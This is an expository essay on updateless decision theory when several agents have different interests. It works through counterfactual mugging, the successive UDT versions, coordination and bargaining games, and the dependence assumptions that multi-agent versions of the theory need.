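# Toy problems for updateless agents with different interests: games, commitments and bargaining

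## Background: policies, games and updateless choice

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose, and game theory studies what happens when several such agents affect one another. In updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposal within decision theory, the agent chooses a complete plan using the beliefs it had before it observed anything, then carries out the part that fits its situation. The proposal is fairly clear for one agent acting alone. But when two updateless agents want different things, the best plan for each depends on how the other picks a plan, and UDT has no rule for that. Much of the work on this difficulty uses toy problems, which are games with a few players, a few moves and payoffs simple enough to work out by hand.

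*Utility* is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before any observation. To update is to revise these probabilities after an observation by the ordinary rules of probability, and the result is the agent's *posterior*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation, such as "take the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it". An *ex ante* judgement of a choice is made before the agent learns which situation it is in, and an *ex post* judgement is made afterwards. The two judgements agree in most everyday problems.

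### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case where they disagree comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts choices reliably, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the deal and asks for the money. The agent had never heard of the deal, so it could not have bound itself by contract beforehand, and it will never meet Omega again.

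| Policy | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Ex ante, paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing. Ex post, the agent knows that the coin landed tails, so paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

The two best-known decision theories both recommend refusing. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an action causes, and evidential decision theory (EDT) counts whatever the action is evidence for. Once Omega asks, neither counts the heads branch. Yet according to LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reference page on the problem, people generally agree that an agent able to commit in advance should do so. For a CDT agent, the timing of that commitment matters. Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* treats Omega's prediction as a copy of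 the agent taken at some moment. A CDT agent that can commit before the copying will agree to pay, because its commitment causes the copy to pay as well. If its first chance to commit comes after the copying, it will refuse, even though nobody has yet revealed how the coin landed.

Several commenters under Nesov's post argued for paying even without a prior commitment. They said that anyone would want, before the toss, to be the sort of agent that pays, and that being that sort of agent just means paying when the time comes. *UDT1.01*, a later recap of the theory, adds that an agent that can foresee itself choosing in a way it now disapproves of has a reason to rewrite itself, so designers should look for a decision procedure the agent would want to keep. This stability argument seems good, but it supports only binding oneself beforehand, which hardly anyone disputes. Someone who thinks the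 $10,000 is gone once the coin has landed can accept the argument and still refuse to pay.

The ex ante verdict also depends on the prior. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a rival being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose the prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega. The paying policy is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and the refusing policy $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. (One commenter used stakes of 10 to 1 and got a threshold of 9/29.) An updateless agent can't ignore No-mega because it has met Omega, since that would be updating. Nesov's problem has a definite answer because its description leaves No-mega out.

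### The formula and its versions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009, nearly five months after Nesov's, and did not yet use the name "updateless". In its simplest form the rule is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w)\, U(w, \pi)$$

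Here *w* runs over the possible worlds, *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of a world, and *U*(*w*, π) is the utility of what happens in that world if the agent's policy is π. An agent that updates on an observation *o* would instead look for the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid o)\, U(w, a)$$

In counterfactual mugging, seeing tails sets the weight of the heads world to zero in this second sum, but the weight stays at ½ in the UDT sum. The other difference is that *U* depends on the whole policy, including what it prescribes for situations that do not arise in *w*. This lets the formula represent a predictor, since the payoff in the heads world depends on what π prescribes for tails.

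An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. In an example from Dai's post, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best policy according to the prior is to state the fraction of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updates would state the same probabilities. The policy already specifies how to respond to evidence, so the agent doesn't need to update the prior it uses to judge the policy.

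In Dai's own presentation, the agent is a program *S* that receives an input (its memories and sense data) and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs *S*, perhaps in several places, and may also contain other programs that always give the same output as *S*. By choosing an output, *S* therefore fixes what happens wherever it or an equivalent program runs, including in Omega's prediction.

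McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out Dai's first two versions side by side. Both use a function *M*, the "mathematical intuition", which gives the probability that the world programs will run in a certain way *E*, on the supposition that the agent behaves in a certain way. In UDT 1.0, an agent that receives input *x* picks the output *y* with the highest value of

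$$\sum_{E} M(x, y, E)\, U(E)$$

In UDT 1.1 it first picks a whole map *f* from inputs to outputs, the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

and only then looks at its input and returns *f*(*x*). How *M* works is an open question. It has to cover logical uncertainty, that is, uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not computed.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 agree in counterfactual mugging, because the agent acts in only one situation. They can diverge when it acts in more than one. In an example from the Alignment Forum page, an experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies. "Always $20" is worth $20, "always $10" is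 worth $10 and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so it takes the $20. A UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads considers only what to do on heads. Suppose it assigns probability *q* to its choosing $20 on tails and treats that as independent of its present choice. Taking $20 is then worth 20*q* and taking $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*), so it takes the $10 if *q* is below one third. If it reasons the same way on tails, with the same belief about its choice on heads, it takes the $10 there too and gets half of what it could have had.

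UDT 2 is a third version, which Dai first wrote down in January 2011 and later posted under the title *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The agent chooses a program to become, and one option is to let the mathematical intuition run for longer and ask again. According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, an essay on why the theory has not extended to several agents, UDT 2 differs from UDT 1.1 in that policies are programs and the agent decides as it goes how long to think about which is best.

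### Three games

In a game, each player picks a strategy, which here means the same as a policy, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player would do better by changing only its own strategy. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. When two players bargain over how to play, the *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs they get if they reach no agreement.

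The tables below give the row player's payoff first. The numbers for stag hunt and Chicken are examples, and other numbers in the same order would also work.

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). So mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, though mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement on it.

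**Stag hunt**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so with probability above ¾. A lack of trust can therefore lead them both to hunt hare.

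**Chicken**

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, neither would gain by switching. This gives two equilibria, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each independently swerves with probability 1/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 5/3, and they crash with probability 4/9.

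The disagreement point is clear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 and also gets 1 in equilibrium. In Chicken, it could be the crash (0, 0), the payoff of 1 that each driver can secure by swerving, or the 5/3 that each gets in the random equilibrium, so anyone who treats Chicken as a bargaining problem has to specify which one they are using.

The gap between ex ante and ex post also appears in games, most clearly with threats. In an example from the Alignment Forum page, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. If she is the sort of person who follows through, Bob does not steal, and the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. Standard game theory nevertheless rules out this equilibrium because *subgame perfection* requires every part of a strategy to be worth carrying out once the occasion arises, and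 Alice would only lose by retaliating after a theft. A UDT agent does not accept that condition. If her policy makes theft rare enough, she seldom has to retaliate, and the policy can be the best one according to her prior.

In the three games, the UDT formula works as before if the other player's behaviour is a fixed fact about the world, even an uncertain one, because that player is then part of *w*. The formula recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, hunting stag if the chance that the other player does too is above ¾, and going straight in Chicken if the other driver swerves more than a third of the time. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) therefore described UDT as a method for a single player who has to regard any others as robots. But if the other player also chooses its policy based on how its opponent chooses, *U*(*w*, π) has no definite value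 until we specify how that player's policy would vary with π.

### What a toy problem is for

A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* wrote that the most productive approach had been to "come up with crisp toy problems and try to solve them", and asked for a toy problem for each of the essay's points. A toy problem in this sense is small enough that one can prove what a specified agent does. If the agent does something plainly bad, the theory behind the agent has a fault, and the proof usually shows where the fault is.

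UDT itself changed in this way. Dai had assumed that an agent which chose the best output for each input would end up with the best overall policy. He then found a small game where that did not seem to follow, which led to UDT 1.1. UDT 2 came from a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT agents, *A* and *B*, where *A* has to answer within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation and *B* has vastly more. Dai writes in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* that *B* is likely to work out *A*'s move by simulating *A* while still deciding its own move. *B* then treats *A*'s move as settled and defects, so having more time to think makes *B* lose the chance to cooperate.

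The problems have to be small because the number of policies grows very fast with the number of rounds. Suppose there are ten rounds, each with one of two observations followed by one of two actions. In the set-up that *UDT1.01* uses, the agent acts at 1,023 histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare.

A bad result in a toy problem does not always count against the theory, though. One commenter on counterfactual mugging jokingly imagined a being who kills the agent's family unless the agent follows "Alphabetic Decision Theory". *UDT1.01* makes the general point that for any policy, one can construct an environment that rewards only that policy and punishes all others. Losing in such an environment reveals nothing about how well an agent reasons. A toy problem is a fair test only if its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, its designer did not tailor that dependence to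 one theory, and there is an agreed standard for doing well. With a single utility function, the standard is expected utility under the prior. In Chicken, expected utility gives a separate standard for each driver, and the two conflict because each driver's best outcome is the other's second worst.

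## Agents that share one utility function

In a common-payoff game, all the players have the same utility function. Expected utility then gives a single ranking of the combinations of policies they could use, so unlike the two drivers in Chicken, they can't disagree about which outcome is best. They may still be in separate rooms, observe different things and run different programs. Vladimir Slepnev argued in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that a player in such a game can use UDT without assuming that the others do.

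### Why the best joint policy is an equilibrium

Call a list of policies, one for each player, a *profile*. Slepnev's argument runs as follows.

1. All players assign the same ex ante expected utility to every profile. (This takes a shared prior as well as a shared utility function, though Slepnev mentions only the utility function.)
2. Some profile π* has the highest expected utility. This always holds if the number of policies is finite.
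3. If one player alone leaves π*, the result is another profile, and by step 2 its expected utility is no higher.
4. So π* is a Nash equilibrium.
5. Each player can therefore work out π* and carry out its own part.

Steps 1 to 4 are a proof. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) trace it to the economists Marschak and Radner, who wrote about teams with a common goal in 1972.

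The argument also covers a single agent that forgets. Slepnev's example is the absent-minded driver, who can't tell which of two motorway exits he has reached. One can treat the driver at each exit as a separate player with the same utility function. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) has a parallel result that in single-player games with imperfect memory, the optimal strategy is also the best of the equilibria that CDT or EDT reasoning supports.

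For step 5, Slepnev proposed that agents in a common-payoff game follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, however their beliefs change during play. In most versions of UDT, an agent instead considers what follows if "this algorithm" gives a certain output, so it has to know which other players run the same algorithm. Slepnev had said for years that this made UDT useless in real life, because it required detailed theorems about other people's minds. His rule requires only that the other players are rational enough and have no incentive to cheat.

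### Whether the others do their part

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone, because π* is a good policy for one player only if the others follow it. A problem from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh illustrates this. Ten people who all want to maximise a donation to charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. One random person becomes a "decider" if the coin lands heads, and nine do if it lands tails. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, the organiser donates $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say nay, the organiser donates $700 either way, and if they disagree, the organiser donates nothing.

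Before anyone learns whether she is a decider, a joint policy of yea is worth ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $550, and a joint policy of nay is worth $700. But someone who learns that she is a decider should assign probability 0.9 to tails. Yea then seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than the $700 from nay.

The $910 figure depends on the other deciders also saying yea. The table gives a decider's ex post expected donation with the others' policy held fixed.

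| | Others' policy is yea | Others' policy is nay |
|---|---|---|
| She says yea | $910 | $10 |
| She says nay | $70 | $700 |

If the others say nay, a decider who has updated still does far better by saying nay. Updating leads her to the wrong answer only when she uses the 90% and also assumes that her answer determines everyone's. The table also shows a second equilibrium, in which everyone says yea, worth $550 ex ante. Anyone who expects the others to say yea should say it too.

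A commenter raised this with Slepnev, asking whether a player is really "justified in assuming" that the others use UDT, or just doesn't need to assume it. Slepnev accepted the correction and added that he was very unsure about the whole idea.

The correction is sound. Slepnev's rule depends on each player expecting the others to look for the best equilibrium, not just any equilibrium. The lack of an incentive to cheat doesn't justify that expectation by itself, since nobody has an incentive to leave the yea equilibrium either. Abram Demski, another commenter, similarly objected that players who each decide on the basis of a Nash equilibrium can end up in a poor one.

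Emmons and colleagues give an example with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another to work. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both make the same trip. If each taxi tosses a fair coin, the expected payoff is 1.5, and neither can improve on it alone, because either destination yields 1.5 when the other taxi tosses a coin. More generally, they prove that a profile is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game if it is locally optimal among profiles in which interchangeable players use the same strategy. A learning algorithm that finds such a local optimum has therefore found an equilibrium, but it may still be well short of the best profile.

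Common payoffs do remove the need to know whether the other player's choice would have varied with one's own. In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, two players get 10 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. A player should choose A whether she learns that the other will make the same choice as she does or that the other will choose A. The same holds in Psy-Kosh's problem once the others' policy is nay. Nay is then worth $700, while yea would be worth $550 if everyone switched together and $10 if only she switched.

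### Copies that must choose differently

The game that led Wei Dai to replace UDT 1.0 with UDT 1.1 has common payoffs too. Omega copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and offers each a choice between A and B. The copies can't communicate, and each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

A UDT 1.0 agent that sees the number 1 asks what its choice implies about the other copy's choice. If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that it chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that it chooses A, so both options are worth $10 and the agent may as well take A. But the copy that sees the number 2 reasons in the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

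A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four maps from numbers to choices without taking its own number into account. Two of the maps, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2", earn $10. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way. If they choose the first map, copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B.

Without the numbers, the copies could do no better than toss coins, like the identical taxis. The numbers let them do better if they agree on which map to use. Slepnev called tie-breaking a technical assumption that every decision theory makes. That is reasonable for exact copies and for a single agent, which can break a tie however it likes, but it is a stronger assumption for players with different programs. If Omega labelled such players with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2, they might not both put the spade first.

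In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) studied this difficulty for players who can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for actions and observations. They found that an earlier method, other-play, is not optimal in this setting because it doesn't consistently break ties between incompatible solutions. Adding a tie-breaking rule made it optimal, but they were not satisfied with this, since research on coordination between strangers had set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

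### The two button games

Slepnev and Demski disagreed about what UDT 1.1 adds. Demski saw choosing a whole policy as a way to select among equilibria. Slepnev replied with two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In the matching game, two agents each win $100 if both press button 1 and $200 if both press button 2. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. Both matching outcomes are equilibria.

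In the obedience game, an experimenter tells each of two agents which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, because obeying raises an agent's payoff from $100 to $500 if the other obeys and from nothing to $100 if the other does not.

Slepnev thinks that UDT 1.0 can solve the matching game but not the obedience game. His UDT 1.0 agent acts on proofs. When it receives an observation, it looks for theorems of the form "if all my instances that receive this observation take this action, the utility is such-and-such". In the matching game, Alice and Bob receive the same observation, so the agent can prove that pressing 1 yields $100 and pressing 2 yields $200. It therefore presses 2.

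In the obedience game, a UDT 1.0 agent told to press button 1 would need to prove that the payoff is $500 if everyone who receives that instruction complies. It can't prove this, because the other player may have received the other instruction, and the theorem doesn't specify that player's action. A UDT 1.1 agent looks for theorems about whole maps from observations to actions. It can prove that "press the button you are told to press" yields $500, so it obeys. On this view, UDT 1.1 lets agents reach equilibria that UDT 1.0 agents could not reach, and does not help them choose between equilibria. Slepnev made the same point with a variant of Dai's game in which both copies prefer the same one of the two outcomes where their actions differ. UDT 1.0 still has no proof to act on in this variant, even though there is no tie to break.

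Demski asked why an agent that assigns probabilities, as Dai's "mathematical intuition" does, would ever disobey. A short calculation supports his doubt. Suppose the other player obeys with probability *r* if the agent obeys, and with probability *s* if the agent disobeys. In expectation, obeying is worth 100 + 400*r* dollars and disobeying is worth 100*s*. Since *s* is at most 1, disobeying is never better, and it ties only if the other player always does the opposite of what the agent does.

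The matching game is now the harder one. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own presses button 2 only if it thinks the other will do so with probability above one third, the same threshold as in the $10-or-$20 example from *Updateless Decision Theory*. Demski granted that a UDT 1.0 agent might well solve the matching game if it believed in the right correlations, but pointed out that nothing in the theory ensures that it will.

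So the two were mostly talking about different versions of UDT 1.0. In the proof-based version, the obedience game is the one that needs UDT 1.1, while in the probabilistic version the matching game is the one that lacks a guarantee. Slepnev acknowledged that the difference might be less clear in a probabilistic setting and said that the only way to find out was to formalise mathematical intuition.

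### Payoffs seen through noise

In all of these games, the players know the payoffs exactly. Jessica Taylor's *Buridan's ass in coordination games* describes a game in which they don't. Two players each choose X or Y. They get 1 each if both choose X, *u* each if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently, where *u* is some number between 0 and 2. They can talk before learning about *u*, but not after. If both saw *u* exactly, they could choose X when *u* is below 1 and Y otherwise, and each would always get the larger of 1 and *u*.

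Suppose instead that each player sees a separate noisy reading, drawn uniformly from the range *u* − *ε* to *u* + *ε*. If *u* is exactly 1, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below 1. Players who follow the old rule then make different choices from each other half the time and get ½ on average.

Taylor proves that no other rule avoids this as long as the players choose independently given their readings. For every pair of policies, there is some *u* at which they lose at least ½ compared with the best possible payoff. Let *f*(*v*) be the probability that player 1 chooses Y after the reading *v*. For a given *u*, the overall probability that player 1 chooses Y is

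$$q(u) = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int_{u-\varepsilon}^{u+\varepsilon} f(v)\,dv$$

If *u* moves by a small amount *δ*, the range of readings gains a strip of width *δ* at one end and loses one at the other, so *q* changes by at most *δ*/2*ε*. This makes *q* continuous. There are three cases.

- If *q*(0) is at least ½, take *u* = 0. Only matching on X pays anything, and player 1 chooses X at most half of the time. The players get at most ½ when they could have had 1.
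- If *q*(2) is at most ½, take *u* = 2. Player 1 chooses Y at most half of the time, so the players get at most ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 when they could have had 2.
- Otherwise *q* is below ½ at 0 and above ½ at 2, so by continuity it equals ½ somewhere in between. At that *u*, player 1 is in effect tossing a fair coin, and player 2 matches it half of the time whatever player 2 does. They get at most half of the best possible payoff. That payoff is at least 1, so they lose at least ½.

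The proof uses the noise only to show that *q* is continuous. Taylor notes that players who see *u* perfectly have the same problem if their policies vary continuously with *u*.

Now let both players also see the same random number *R*, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of *u*. In a simple version of Taylor's solution, both compute the threshold *T* = 1 + *wR*, where *w* is a small width, and choose Y only if their reading is above *T*. They choose differently only if *T* falls between their two readings. The readings are at most 2*ε* apart, so this has a probability of at most 2*ε*/*w*, and it costs them at most 2. They can also match on the worse option, but only when *u* is so close to 1 that this costs at most *w* + *ε*. Hence

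$$\text{expected loss} \le w + \varepsilon + \frac{4\varepsilon}{w}$$

With *w* = 2√*ε*, the bound is 4√*ε* + *ε*. For *ε* = 0.0001, the players lose at most about 0.04 at any value of *u*, whereas without the shared number they lose at least 0.5 at some value. The last step of the impossibility proof fails here because the players' choices are no longer independent, although Player 1's probability of choosing Y still passes through ½.

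Taylor extends the method to any common-payoff game with noisy payoffs. The players use the shared number to pick a whole profile and are more likely to pick one that looks better. The expected loss goes to zero as the noise does. In general, the players can't rule out disagreement. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) considers two players who share randomness but want to sample from slightly different distributions. If the distributions are a distance *δ* apart (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), a known protocol keeps the chance of disagreement to at most 2*δ*/(1 + *δ*), and the paper proves that no protocol can guarantee less. At *δ* = 0.01, that is about 2%.

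Several commenters replied to Taylor that the shared number matters only for worst-case guarantees. If the players have a prior over *u*, they can agree on a fixed threshold and accept that it works badly for a few values. Suppose *u* is uniform between 0 and 2 and the threshold is 1. The players risk a mismatch only if *u* is within *ε* of 1, which has probability *ε*, and they then choose differently about a third of the time. Their expected loss is roughly *ε*/3, far below the bound for the random threshold. The shared number helps only if an adversary picks *u* to make the players fail and can't see *R* beforehand.

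Taylor agreed that players with a prior don't need randomness, but thought a worst-case guarantee was still worth having when the environment is hard to model. Another commenter added that nobody can write down the true prior. The reply still seems decisive for UDT as defined, because an updateless agent judges its policy by its prior and not by the worst case. But Taylor's game does expose a weakness in Slepnev's rule. A tiny change in the payoffs can change which profile is best, so two players with slightly different payoff estimates may carry out parts of different profiles. Taylor also expected these sudden switches to hinder the first step of a three-step plan for decision theory, whose second step was to allow different utility functions.

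### Groups that can enforce their best outcome

Slepnev suggested going a little beyond common payoffs, to games where the players may have different utility functions as long as some group of them can jointly enforce the highest expected utility that each member could get. UDT doesn't support this kind of decision, but he thought it should be obvious.

Stag hunt meets the condition, because both hunters get their highest payoff, 4, when they both hunt stag, and together they can guarantee that outcome. Demski agreed that the extension solves stag hunt, and asked whether cooperative oracles, a proposed device for agents that reason about one another, would formalise it. Each hunter still needs to believe that the other will hunt stag with probability above ¾. The extension gives them a reason to think so, since no other outcome would give the other hunter a higher payoff.

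The condition needs to be stricter when more than one group meets it. Suppose three people must vote on which of them will die, and all three die if the vote is tied. Any two can save themselves by voting against the third. Each of the three pairs can therefore enforce its members' best outcome, but a voter has no basis for choosing which pair to join.

The Prisoner's Dilemma fails the condition. Each player's highest payoff is 5, which they get only when the other gets 0, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Slepnev regarded this exclusion as a sanity check, because cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires detailed proofs about the other player to prevent cheating. He was a little worried that his approach also excludes the perfectly symmetric case, but preferred to leave that to a theory of bargaining.

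The two pieces of information from the cooperation game now lead to different choices. If a player learns that the other will make the same choice as she does, she should cooperate, because she then gets 3 instead of 1. If she learns that the other will cooperate, she should defect and get 5 instead of 3.

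## What a formal problem must specify when interests differ

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore needs a forecast of the other player's choice and also needs to know whether that choice would have been different if she had chosen differently. Writing out the UDT formula for two agents shows where this information is needed.

### The missing term

Give each agent *i* its own prior *P*ᵢ and its own utility function *U*ᵢ. The ex ante expected utility of agent 1 is then

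$$EU_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \sum_{w} P_1(w)\, U_1(w, \pi_1, \pi_2)$$

This depends on two policies, and agent 1 chooses only one of them. Agent 2 has the same difficulty in reverse. To get something that agent 1 can maximise, we have to state the probability *D*₁(π₂ | π₁) that agent 2 has the policy π₂, on the supposition that agent 1 has the policy π₁. The rule then becomes

$$\pi_1^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} \sum_{\pi_2} D_1(\pi_2 \mid \pi_1) \sum_{w} P_1(w)\, U_1(w, \pi_1, \pi_2)$$

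*D*₁ is a *dependence assumption*, a stated rule for how one agent's policy would differ if another agent's policy differed. (The formula also assumes that agent 2's policy doesn't vary with the actual world *w*, which is reasonable if agent 2 chooses from its prior too.)

UDT leaves this assumption unspecified. In the version that McAllister wrote out, it belongs in the "mathematical intuition" *M*(*f*, *E*), because *E* covers how the other agents' programs run. Standard game theory does supply such an assumption. According to *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), a game lacks a probability distribution that an ordinary decision problem has, and game theorists use a solution concept such as Nash equilibrium to obtain it. Nash equilibrium assumes that nobody else would change strategy if one player did.

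*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) dropped that assumption. Its models include a function that takes a state of the world, a player and an alternative strategy, and gives the state that would result if the player switched to that strategy. In that state, the other players may have switched strategies too. A player is rational if her actual strategy does at least as well as every alternative would do in the states that the function gives for that alternative. This function has the same role as *D*₁.

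### One matrix, three answers

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used so far (3 or 0 for a cooperator, 5 or 1 for a defector). Suppose a player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability *r* if she cooperates and with probability *s* if she defects. Cooperating is then worth 3*r* and defecting is worth 5*s* + (1 − *s*), so she should cooperate if

$$3r > 1 + 4s$$

| Dependence assumption | *r* and *s* | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Outcome |
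|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | *r* = 1, *s* = 0 | 3 | 1 | Both cooperate |
| Independent choosers | *r* = *s* | 3*r* | 1 + 4*r* | Both defect |
| Readable programs | Vary with the programs | Varies | Varies | Many are possible |

Exact copies in the same situation do the same thing, which gives *r* = 1 and *s* = 0. If the other player is less similar and matches her choice with probability *q*, whichever choice it is, she should still cooperate when *q* is above 5/7.

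Not everyone accepts *r* = 1 and *s* = 0, even for copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* considers two players who know they think alike. One player's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates, but doesn't cause the other to do so. A causal decision theorist therefore uses *r* = *s* and defects.

Updatelessness alone does not determine whether an agent cooperates with its copy, even though both choose a whole policy from the same prior. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) showed this in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They drew decision problems as causal graphs with a separate node for the agent's policy, then compared what each theory computes. An updateless version of CDT considers the physical effects of changing its policy. A physical change to one copy leaves the other as it was, so this agent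 defects. Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, treats the policy as a logical fact about the source code that both copies share. Changing that fact changes both copies, so an FDT agent cooperates. An updateless version of EDT also cooperates, because its own policy is evidence about its twin's.

All three theories are updateless. MacDermott and colleagues add that updatelessness makes no difference in the twin version of any game where each player makes a single choice without observing anything, because the players have nothing to update on.

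In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) claimed that FDT works equally well with one agent and with several. The twin case supports this claim for copies, provided the agent already knows what a logical change would affect. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say how an agent would find that out, even in principle. A causal decision theorist could estimate the effects of an action by running a randomised trial on similar agents. Nobody has defined a change in how a program compiles everywhere at once precisely enough to design such an experiment.

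Independent choosers both defect, as in the usual analysis. Halpern and Pass give an example that falls between independent choosers and exact copies. Two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain *g*, and being sued costs *p*. Each firm believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability *ε*, and that the other firm would then sue as well. Suing is therefore worth *g* − *εp* and holding back is worth 0, so neither firm sues if *εp* is larger than *g*. In the matrix above, *r* would be 1 and *s* would be 1 − *ε*, and cooperating would be the better choice once *ε* exceeded ½.

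If each player instead submits a program that can read the other's, the answer depends on which programs they submit. Halpern and Pass cite results by Tennenholtz (2004) and by Kalai and colleagues (2010) showing that such players can sustain any outcome, or lottery over outcomes, that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself. Here each player can guarantee itself 1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify. So does a lottery in which, with probability 2/3, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and otherwise both cooperate. Its expected payoffs are 13/3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

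*Dependency Equilibria*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, also allows dependence between the players' actions, but without players reading each other's programs. It defines an equilibrium in which a player may hold a different belief about the other's action for each of her own. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because a player who expects the other to defect either way does best to defect.

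A theorem by Halpern and Pass shows that rationality rules out few strategies when the others' strategies can depend in any way on one player's choice. The theorem assumes that all players are rational, that each believes the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, and so on for beliefs about beliefs. These assumptions rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative, either at the start or after other strategies have been ruled out in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best payoff from cooperating is 3 and the worst from defecting is 1, so both actions survive. If the others' strategies stay fixed when one player switches, cooperation is ruled out immediately. A formal problem for UDT must therefore specify this dependence as well as the payoff matrix.

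### Demski's argument

Abram Demski thought that the trouble went deeper than a missing input. His *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, from 2019, has an argument with roughly these premises:

1. A UDT agent chooses its policy without looking at what other agents have chosen.
2. Two UDT agents therefore have to choose "at the same time".
3. Agents seem to need learning to find an equilibrium.
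4. Different agents have no common prior.

Demski concluded that UDT provides no conceptual tools for coordination between agents, and suspected that better models would depart from it significantly.

Choosing a policy without first observing the other player is an advantage against an agent that updates. In Chicken, if the other driver will learn the UDT agent's policy and choose the best response to it, the UDT agent can go straight and get a payoff of 5. When both players are UDT agents, Demski compares the situation to both writing their decisions on slips of paper without seeing each other's, which is a poor way to coordinate.

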